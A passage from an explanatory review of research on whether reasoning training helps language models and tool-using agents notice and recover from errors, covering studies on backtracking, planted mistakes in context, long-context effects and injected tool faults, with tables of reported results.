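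Kou and colleagues also taught a small model to use "Wait" by training it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with the word. The model then used it about 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of RL, it never used the word in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Other training recipes made the word more frequent when the base model already used it.

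So a model doesn't need to say "wait" to benefit from reasoning RL, and models that do say it probably learned to do so from text. But Kou and colleagues traced only the word, so their results don't show whether the underlying behaviour has to be present before RL begins.

### Whether checking and backtracking cause the improvement

Gandhi and colleagues investigated that question by changing what a model did before RL. They first gave two base models of about three billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of RL on Countdown. Both scored similarly low at first, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy rose.

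They tracked four behaviours: self-verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target to the available numbers). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before RL, and it self-verified and backtracked more as its performance improved. Llama did little of either throughout. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model seldom backtracked, so size alone did not remove the difference.

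This comparison can't establish a cause, because Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore "primed" Llama before RL by training it on 1,000 example solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours. One set displayed all four behaviours, and the others displayed backtracking alone or with one other behaviour. They also made a set with only wrong answers and two control sets, one with an empty chain of thought and one with meaningless filler as long as the real examples.

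| Model before RL | Countdown result after RL |
|---|---|
| Qwen | About 60% |
| Llama | About 30% |
| Llama, primed with empty chains or filler | About 30–35% |
| Llama, primed with all four behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Llama, primed with the same behaviours but wrong answers | Same as with right answers |

The filler result rules out the explanation that Llama only needed to write more, and the wrong-answer result shows that it wasn't learning correct solutions from the examples. When the examples displayed all four behaviours, RL strengthened backtracking and self-verification and weakened the other two.

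Examples about Countdown might have taught Llama something specific to that game, so Gandhi and colleagues ran another experiment with general maths text. They searched 200,000 documents from two maths collections for the behaviours and found that self-verification and backtracking were rare. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the behaviours and one nearly free of them, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both in the same question-and-answer format. After training on the rich set, Llama improved under RL about as much as Qwen had, but after training on the other set it improved little.

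Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are a causal factor in improvement under RL. Their experiments support this for this model and this game, because changing the examples while holding the RL procedure fixed made a large difference. It is less clear which feature of the examples caused the gain. Every successful priming set included backtracking, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of self-verification. No set contained sensible worked solutions without backtracking, so part of the gain could come from coherent arithmetic, which filler lacks. The experiment with maths text helps here because its control set contained real maths, but the two sets came from different documents and may have differed in other ways.

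Evidence from Countdown doesn't show that models in general need these behaviours to improve. Trial and error works well in Countdown, and it is easy to check a total against the target. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that a task without such a check might favour other behaviours.

The unprimed Llama may be the most important case for the argument about agents. It received the same RL as Qwen but never learned to check or backtrack much, so the first premise holds only for models that already do these things sometimes. Current base models probably do, since their training data increasingly include reasoning models' chains of thought. Kou and colleagues found "wait" in all four base models of the recent Qwen3.5 family.

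### Why practice with dead ends matters

A mathematical result helps explain what RL adds once a model can already go back a step. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) treats reasoning as a search through a road network. A road leads from the start to a fork with W branches. Each branch contains K pairs of junctions in sequence. L parallel roads join the two junctions in each pair, and a single road leads to the next pair. Each branch stops at an end point, and one of these end points is the target.

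The model picks each move based only on the road it has just travelled and the direction it went, with no memory of earlier moves or information about where the target is. Initially, it has learned the map and chooses at random among the roads open to it. Wei and Kim then compare two ways of training it further.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the shortest routes from the start to the end points. These routes all run forwards, so the model learns to keep going forwards but not how to retreat. Suppose there are five parallel roads in each pair, and the model is returning from a wrong end point. After it crosses back over a pair, one road continues towards the fork and five lead back towards the wrong end point. The model still chooses at random here, so it has a one in six chance of continuing its retreat. If it turns round instead, its training makes it keep going forwards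 until it reaches the wrong end point again.

In RL, the model explores and earns a reward for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every step. It learns to keep moving in the direction it is facing, whether forwards or back. Its expected search time is proportional to W × K, whereas the time after supervised fine-tuning is proportional to W × L^K, which grows exponentially with the length of a branch. With 15 branches (W), 15 pairs (K) and five parallel roads (L), the RL-trained model needed about 900 steps in simulation, while the L^K factor alone is 5^15, or about 30 billion.

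Imitation can teach backtracking if the demonstrations include wrong turns. Supervised fine-tuning fails here because its demonstrations contain none. When the starting model instead imitates the RL-trained model's routes, wrong turns included, it learns to search as efficiently as that model. Developers can therefore distil the skill (pass it from one model to another through examples). The advantage comes from training on failed attempts, and RL is one way to generate them.

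The theorem also doesn't cover how a model detects that it has gone wrong. The only way out of an end point is back, so the model can't treat a failed branch as a promising one. Every run continues until it reaches the target, so all runs get the same reward for success and the model learns only from the penalty on length. Real reasoning RL often limits or penalises length too, but a real model can also stop early with a wrong answer.

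A simple aid outside the model can replace much of this learned skill. If software stops the model from taking the same road twice in the same direction, search time after supervised fine-tuning falls from exponential to W × K × L. A harness that records failed attempts might help an agent in a similar way.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable benefit in small language models. Its main task also asks for a route through a network, but the model sees only the connections from its current position. A model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 3.8% of the puzzles after training to imitate correct routes. It solved 76.5% when it also trained on failed attempts in which a program had marked the right point to return to. This training was supervised, so the result supports Wei and Kim's point that exposure to failure matters more than the use of RL.

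Beresnev and colleagues conclude that a model learns to produce a valid backtrack more easily than it learns when to abandon a line of work and where to resume. Even in the successful model, only 47.7% of backtracks returned to the exact choice where it had gone wrong. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, an untrained model backtracked about 114 times per puzzle and solved none. Training that included failures cut this to between four and five backtracks and raised the success rate to 50%, but only 14.4% of the backtracks returned to the exact choice. On small Sudokus, tripling the training on failed attempts improved the backtracks but usually reduced the number of puzzles solved.

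### Counting the signs of correction

Counting backtracks is an unreliable way to rank models, since it would have put the untrained Blocksworld model first. Counting uses of "wait" is no more reliable, because a model can write the word without correcting anything.

Kou and colleagues tested how reliably "wait" signals an error. They gave a model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before RL, the open model OLMo-3 did so after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct beginnings. After RL, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become better at telling errors from correct steps, but also somewhat more likely to write "wait" when there was no error. This is fairly direct evidence for the first premise's claim about noticing errors, although it comes from a single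 training run and covers only arithmetic errors.

Whether such a change helps depends on how common errors are. Suppose these rates applied to every step of a run in which 1% of steps are wrong. In 1,000 steps, RL would lead the model to flag about three more of the ten errors, but also about 54 more correct steps, or roughly 20 extra false alarms for each extra error caught. If the model repaired 90% of the errors it flagged, the change would fix more steps than it spoiled only if fewer than about 4% of the extra false alarms spoiled correct work. In a chain of thought, a false alarm may only make the model repeat a calculation, but it might lead an agent to undo a correct edit.

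Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to label corrections, and such labels can be unreliable. In a small blind check by Kou and colleagues, human experts found that the share of sentences containing a revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over RL. One AI judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's labels showed a rise. Gandhi and colleagues' accuracy results don't depend on an AI judge.

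The length of a chain of thought is also a poor measure of how much a model checks and backtracks. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used RL with a penalty on long answers, which made chains of thought 30–50% shorter than the starting model's. On a set of competition problems, the number of reasoning steps stayed about the same, but each step used fewer words, and behaviours such as backtracking made up a larger share of the steps.

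A better measure is how often a model reaches the right answer after something has gone wrong. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used it in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* to compare "thinking" models, which write long chains of thought, with "instruct" models, trained mainly to follow instructions. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 responses from 15 open models. Thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses, depending on the benchmark, and instruct models in 3–15%. The table shows how often answers were right when GPT-4o found at least one fault in the reasoning.

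| Benchmark | Material | Thinking models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Maths | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles | Visual puzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in 14 fields | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista | Maths with images | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU | Knowledge with images | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 | Logical arguments | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Thinking models recovered from faults more than twice as often as instruct models on three benchmarks, about as often on two, and less than half as often on LogiQA2. The LogiQA2 result is partly due to the definition of a fault, which includes skipped steps and lucky guesses, so a model that skips a step and happens to be right counts as having recovered. Instruct models took such shortcuts in 34.2% of their LogiQA2 responses, compared with 20.3% for thinking models, and also scored higher overall. They probably benefited more from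 quick, correct guesses on that benchmark than from any skill at correcting mistakes.

Nyandwi and colleagues had a thinking model and an instruct model answer each of 250 maths problems eight times, and compared responses to the same problem with and without self-correction. Responses with self-correction were right more often, by 27 percentage points for the thinking model and 8 points for the instruct model. Problem difficulty can't explain this difference, so the thinking model's corrections seem to be better as well as more frequent.

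RL may not fully explain that, because these are finished models whose developers combined several kinds of training. In the OLMo-3 family, Nyandwi and colleagues examined versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not yet RL. The thinking version already corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, and the instruct version in 1.0%. Imitating chains of thought was enough to produce the habit, as Wei and Kim's result on distillation would suggest.

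The benefit of self-correction also appears to shrink as models grow. Among thinking models from one family on MathVista, responses with self-correction were right more often than those without it, by 30 percentage points at two billion parameters but only 5.9 points at 32 billion. The largest model still corrected itself in 61.3% of its responses. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so more of its corrections may be checks on work that was already right.

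## Testing whether models recover from errors placed in their context

How often a model corrects itself depends both on how often it makes mistakes and on how well it responds to them. Researchers can separate the two by putting a known mistake into the model's chain of thought, or into the earlier turns of a conversation, and letting the model continue. They compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the same problems without the planted mistake. If a model solves 90% of the problems without the mistake and 60% with it, the mistake has reduced the number of problems it solves by a third.

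### Choosing the error and scoring the response

The result depends heavily on what the researchers plant and where.

| Choice | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| Who made the error | An error from a program or another model may look out of place, which makes it easier to spot. The model's own errors are harder to collect, but they are the ones it has to catch in use |
| How plausible it is | The model only has to ignore a stray paragraph about history, but it has to check a tidy wrong solution |
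| How early it comes | An early error leaves less correct work to compare it with, and more later work can build on it |
| Where it sits | In the current chain of thought, an error reads as the model's own unfinished thinking. In an earlier turn, it reads as a finished answer |

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compares how models respond to errors inserted by a program and to errors that a fine-tuned model had made. The test cuts off each solution just after the first error, then checks whether the model flags the error in the next step and fixes it in the step after that. The models never fixed an error without flagging it first.

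*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes after a planted error: the model corrects it, carries it through to a wrong answer, or silently bypasses it and still gets the right answer. Most studies score only the final answer, so they count a bypass as a recovery, even though the model may never have noticed the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) plants errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the reasoning, and scores the rest of the reasoning and the final answer separately.

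### Whether old mistakes cause new ones

The evidence for self-conditioning comes from an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which models kept a running sum. Each model received a dictionary that gave every word a number, such as 88 for "alarm", −31 for "coach" and −64 for "doubt". It then received one word per turn and had to reply with the new total, so the correct replies to those three words in order would be 88, 57 and −7. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But without a chain of thought, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

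To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varying the share that were wrong from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models.

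Qwen3 models with thinking turned on behaved differently. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This result is encouraging for the argument about agents, but the experiment tested whether old mistakes cause new ones, not whether the model repairs the old ones. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model made the right change to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. In the horizon formula, the result therefore concerns e, the chance of making a mistake, rather than the chances of noticing and repairing one.

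### Explaining the stability of thinking models

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. RL may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in their context. Or the models may have been stable because the software deletes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so they reason afresh on each new turn. The models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which gives some support to the second explanation. A model that ignores its earlier answers can avoid being misled by the errors in them without detecting those errors.

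Removing history also helps models that don't think first. When Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B see only its most recent turns, it kept an accurate sum for longer, and it did better the fewer turns it saw. This works because each total depends only on the previous total and the new word, but a coding agent that remembered only its last few actions would forget what it had already tried.

Writing a chain of thought does not seem to be enough to stop past errors from hurting a model's performance. Sinha and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, and the models still did worse as the error rate in their history rose. These models stopped reasoning unless their old reasoning stayed in their context, so the experiment had to keep it there. They therefore differed from the Qwen3 thinking models both in training and in what their context contained. To separate the effects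 of these two differences, researchers could run an RL-trained model with its old reasoning left in and compare it with the same model before RL.

Telling the Gemma models to recheck the total at every turn helped early on, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy later collapsed. The same instruction barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

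Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested RL more directly in *Pigeonholing*. They planted wrong answers either as a user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier replies. As a result, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about 38% worse on maths and 40% worse on coding. Repeating a mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least a further 14%. Nam and colleagues then trained small models of two to four billion parameters. Ordinary RL with checked answers did not solve the problem, but models trained with RL on problems that came with planted errors did 43–60% better in misleading contexts than those given ordinary RL.

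This is evidence against the idea that reasoning RL by itself makes a model resist errors in its history. In ordinary reasoning RL, each problem starts with a clean context, so the model practises dealing with mistakes in its current chain of thought but not with a long record of earlier ones. Practice in the particular situation seems to matter, as it did with Ross's car.

An accurate record can also replace the skill of correcting errors. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, and Serval (2026) tested it on a much simpler task in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Serval had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a long list of records and number each reply. About 100 steps in, Serval raised the number in one of the model's past replies by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept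 counting from the wrong number. It only had to add one each time, so the failure was not due to hard arithmetic. When every later message included the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

### Knowing that a draft is wrong and still following it

A model may notice an error and still be influenced by it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with a wrong solution, told them to check the solution, and asked for a new one. The wrong solutions were plausible because they came from capable open models, and all the problems were ones that those models solved only some of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems from the 2025 HMMT, a maths competition, and on the Game of 24, a version of Countdown in which the target is always 24.

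| Model | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, one wrong draft | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 79.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 77.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 78.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 78.5% | 43.4% |

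The strongest models lost little or no accuracy, though the HMMT set had only 21 problems. The open models lost considerably more. Their new solutions to the Game of 24 were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than the solutions they wrote without seeing it, so they were partly reusing its approach.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues also looked only at runs in which the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these runs, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than they had without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B did not. It got 33.9% of the HMMT problems right in these runs, compared with 58.6% without a draft. The comparison is rough because the selected runs may cover a different mix of problems. But selecting runs with a correct verdict should favour the model, so the remaining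 gap shows that failing to notice the error was not its only obstacle.

Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples in which the model judged a draft wrong and started again without referring to the draft. With a wrong draft in its context, the model's accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one set of competition problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on another. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

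Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found a similar gap when the bad material was in the chain of thought itself. They tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and began each model's reasoning with one of four kinds of text:

- rambling with no content
- reasoning about an unrelated question
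- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a flawed solution to the right question

All four lowered accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original value. When asked to judge reasoning about an unrelated question, the larger models could nearly always tell that it was unhelpful, yet they often continued it when it appeared as their own. Their failure to recover from flawed solutions is harder to interpret, because the models were also poor at identifying such solutions and may not have noticed the flaw.

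Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text helped most with flawed solutions and with full-length reasoning about an altered question, but even in those cases accuracy reached at most about half its normal level. Yang and colleagues read 30 failed runs in which the 70-billion-parameter model had started with a short piece of unrelated reasoning. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered at least once but only rechecked details within the wrong problem. An agent could make a similar mistake by carefully testing a change to the wrong file.

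Larger models recovered less well than smaller ones from short, unrelated openings. The distilled models learned to reason by imitation, so their failures are weaker evidence about RL, but Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in the EXAONE Deep models, which were trained with RL.

### Dead ends that continue to do harm

These experiments planted text from outside the model's own run, whereas Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied lines of reasoning that models had abandoned on their own. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet diagram the steps in each chain of thought and mark the abandoned branches. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps in those branches. In all ten models tested, answers with a lower fraction were more often right than other answers to the same question.

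That could be because a run that is going badly produces both dead ends and wrong answers. Feng and colleagues therefore took 240 chains of thought that had led to wrong answers, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the failed branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

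| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points, so abandoning a line of work does not fully undo its influence. However, Feng and colleagues chose only runs that ended in failure, which probably contained unusually harmful branches. Deleting a typical dead end might help less, or might hurt if the model then tried the same approach again.

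Feng and colleagues also compared responses to the same question and found that most models were less accurate when they spent a larger share of their reasoning reviewing earlier steps. This seems to conflict with Nyandwi and colleagues' finding that responses with self-correction were more often right, but that study measured whether a response contained any correction, not how much of it was spent reviewing. Making at least one correction may be a good sign even if a model that spends much of its response on checks may be stuck.

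### Why one large study found near-complete recovery

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a much more positive conclusion. They took correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models and interfered with them at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They used seven kinds of interference, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. Each model then continued eight times from its own altered reasoning. On maths, science and logic problems, the models nearly always recovered, though less reliably when the interference came early or the model was small. The strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row, with some reasoning of their own between them.

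Von Recum et al. and Yang et al. both tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of models alone can't explain the difference in results. Their tests differed a great deal.

| Study | What the model had to overcome | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Recum and colleagues | Usually one bad step after its own correct reasoning | Ones that every tested model had solved | Nearly full recovery |
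| Yang and colleagues | Bad reasoning from the very start, often a whole chain of thought | General benchmarks | Accuracy down by up to 92% |
| Cheng and colleagues | A complete, plausible wrong solution in the prompt | Ones that strong open models often failed | Typically 10–20% worse on maths for open models |
| Feng and colleagues | Its own abandoned branch | Competition maths that the model had got wrong | 8–14 points better once the branch was deleted |

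A model that has already set up the problem correctly can check a bad step against that setup. If the problem is easy for the model, it also has ability to spare for correcting the error. A model that starts from a complete wrong solution has neither advantage.

The scoring also made recovery look more complete. Von Recum and colleagues counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations were right. If interference lowered the chance of success from 100% to 90% on every problem, the model would still count as robust on about 99.5% of them. The researchers report that a stricter measure, requiring all eight to be right, also supported their conclusion, but small losses are hard to see in their main results.

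Their results come closest to Yang and colleagues' when the designs are most alike. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated opening placed 10% of the way through raised the share of problems that passed by an average of 20.5 percentage points, so the models must have been failing at least that share without it. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step at the same point raised the share by only 0.9 points, because few problems were failing without it.

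Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. They appeared in about 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning, rose sharply after interference and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its meaning, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other interference. The paraphrase also changed the style in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the reduced doubt caused the drop in accuracy.

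For most of the models, recovery also lengthened the rest of the chain of thought, by 9–32% after a wrong step and by at least 50% after the Wikipedia paragraph.

An agent's first error is usually one wrong step among many right ones, like the errors in von Recum and colleagues' study. If the agent misses the error and builds on it, its context becomes more like a complete wrong solution, from which models recover less well. So how soon an agent notices an error matters, as well as whether it notices it at all.

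### Long contexts suppress checking

Agents also have to notice errors in much longer contexts than models face in a typical maths test. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems alone, after long passages of Shakespeare, after an earlier unrelated question, or alongside a second problem. The models generally reasoned less when context was added, using up to 74% fewer tokens. On olympiad maths, the Shakespeare text cut GPT-OSS-120B's average chain of thought from about 24,200 tokens to 11,900, and its accuracy from 73.8% to 64.0%. The losses were mainly on medium and hard problems.

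Most of the reduction in length was in checking. In Qwen3-32B's chains of thought, the part before the first candidate answer became 12% shorter and the part after it 36% shorter. To check that the irrelevant text was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from finished chains of thought and had the model write them again with different amounts of irrelevant text before the problem. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. It also wrote "wait" about half as often with the 16,000 tokens. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the added text must have made the model more likely to stop.

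The model also became more confident without good reason. Rodionov and colleagues had it rate its confidence in the same unfinished solutions with and without the irrelevant text. It gave the highest rating to 41% of them without the text and 85% with it.

Forcing another check helped less when the irrelevant text remained. Rodionov and colleagues took solutions that Gemma 4 31B had written after the Shakespeare text and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the text still there and to 71.8% with it removed. They also trained a small model on problems with irrelevant text added. The model kept checking its work, and its chains of thought returned almost to their normal length, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8% after 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation.

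Rodionov and colleagues did not test agents, and the effect may not carry over to them because an agent's context is mostly relevant to its task. If it does carry over, an agent would become less likely to notice errors, especially quiet ones, as its run went on, whereas the horizon formula treats the chance of noticing as constant. For an agent that repairs 90% of the errors it notices, noticing 25% of errors instead of 50% would raise the chance that any given step ruins the task by about 40%.

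An agent's context also accumulates its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues searched labelled records of failed agent runs for cases that resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating an earlier mistake until the run failed. They estimated that such cases made up roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping task, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text. They classified the cases by hand, and an agent can repeat a mistake for reasons other than self-conditioning.

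These findings suggest that a harness should remove old errors from an agent's context, though this doesn't remove them from the files or databases the agent has changed. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this on a task in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. They stopped runs at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value, edited the record of its actions, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured recovery as the share of the next few unfinished entries that ended up correct.

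Recovery was 66% when a note truthfully described the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. In another version, Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, while the grid still held the wrong one. Recovery was 44%, compared with 50% when they left the error in the record. The rewritten record contained the right value, but nothing in it indicated to the new model that the entry still needed fixing.

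## Testing whether agents notice and repair errors while using tools

Outside such experiments, nobody tells an agent that it has made a mistake. It has to notice the error from what its tools return, and then act on it. Kwa and colleagues found that o1 repeated failed actions far less often than an older GPT-4 model, an early sign that newer models do this better. In their full counts of failed runs, o1 also abandoned tasks more often.

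| Type of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The drop in repeated actions is what we would expect if reasoning RL teaches a model to give up approaches that are failing. The same habit could explain the rise in early abandonment, if the model gives up the task as well as the approach. But part of the rise occurs because each failed run has only one label, so when one type of failure becomes rarer, the others take up a larger share. If we leave out the repeated actions, abandonment rises only from 42% of GPT-4's remaining failures to 53% of o1's.

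We can't tell from the counts whether reasoning training caused either change, because the two models used different harnesses, came out about a year apart, and differ in much besides reasoning RL. o1 also completed more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and a model may well give up more often on a task that is beyond it. A fair comparison would test how two models that are as similar as possible apart from reasoning training respond to the same failure.

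### Breaking tools on purpose

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, came closer to this by making tools fail deliberately. The 24 tasks involved simulated file systems, travel bookings, vehicle controls and similar environments. Software between the agent and its tools introduced at most one fault per run, usually within the first few calls:

- **Timeout:** the tool returned a timeout error.
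- **Missing tool:** an error message reported that the tool was unavailable.
- **Renamed parameter:** the tool rejected the call because it did not recognise an argument.
- **Silent corruption:** the call succeeded, but the result was wrong. A number might be 20–60% too high or too low, or a list might lack an item.

The first three faults are obvious, while the last is subtle. Six models ran 1,920 trials, a fifth of which contained no fault. Without being told which trials contained a fault, another language model read the tool call, the result and what the agent said next, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's in 86% of the trials that both had judged.

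| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem | Agent reached the expected end state |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| Worked normally | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of loud faults, and the rate barely changed with the error message they received. They noticed only 58.8% of quiet faults, where the tool returned a corrupted result. Even that figure overstates their detection, because they also reported problems with a quarter of good results and so would have flagged some corrupted ones by chance. If they raised false alarms at the same rate whether or not there was a fault, they detected about 44% of quiet faults and 88% of loud ones.

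In the last column, Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in exactly the same state as a separate fault-free run by the same model on the same task. But models vary from run to run, and two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that figure.

Corruption looks almost harmless by this measure because it changed what the agent read, not the data in the environment. If an agent reads a wrong fuel level and reports it, the user is misinformed, but the simulated car is still in the right state. The measure therefore misses much of the harm from quiet errors.

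The same problem makes it hard to tell whether noticing a fault helps agents recover. Corruption was both the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to recover from, which makes the overall recovery rates misleading. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs in which they noticed the fault and in 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. The ratio fell to about 1.3, and was no longer statistically significant, once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running.

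Telling agents to check after every tool call whether the result matched their expectations did not clearly help them notice errors. Only one pair of models received this instruction. Their rates of noticing errors rose by 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

### Whether reasoning models handled the faults better

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an instruct model from the same family. The table shows the reasoning model's result minus the instruct model's, in percentage points, for runs with the same task and fault.

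| Family | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek (R1 and V3) | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

The reasoning models were quicker to try something else, but they noticed fewer faults and recovered no more often. This is evidence against the third premise, that better correction in a chain of thought carries over to agents, though its strength depends on several features of the test.

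The most important limitation is how the judge identified noticing. An agent that noticed a fault but said nothing counted as not having noticed. A reasoning model might spot a wrong value in its private thinking and change course without mentioning it. If the judge did not see that thinking, such cases would produce the table's pattern of less noticing and more changes of plan. The comparison also covers only runs with faults, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning models were worse at telling bad results from good ones or reported fewer problems of every kind.

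Changing the next action after a fault is not always an improvement. Each fault occurred only once, so after a timeout the agent could have succeeded by repeating the same call.

The three pairs also differ in what they compare. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one model that can run with or without thinking, so its pair tests the effect of writing a chain of thought, not the effect of training. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The Qwen3 pair, two separately trained models, is the most informative and shows the largest differences in noticing errors and changing plans.

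Finally, the reasoning models had only 2,048 tokens for thinking, and stronger models have since replaced all six. The uncertainty range for recovery is from 9.3 points worse to 4.5 points better, and variation between runs would hide part of any real benefit. A large advantage in recovery is therefore unlikely for these models and faults, but the results are weak evidence that reasoning training makes agents less observant.

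### Errors that survive an agent's own checks

The faults in Kraishan's experiment came from outside the agent, whereas *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer agents on their own mistakes. Each of the benchmark's 73 tasks asks an agent to build one feature of a real program in two to ten stages. In one task, the first stage creates a command that starts a job, the second adds a command that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and the third lets jobs take files as input. The agent builds each stage on its own earlier code. Hidden tests check every stage, but the agent never sees the results.

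| Agent's model | First stage passed | Whole feature passed | Earlier failure unnoticed in the next stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% | 95.6% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 34.2% | 90.2% |
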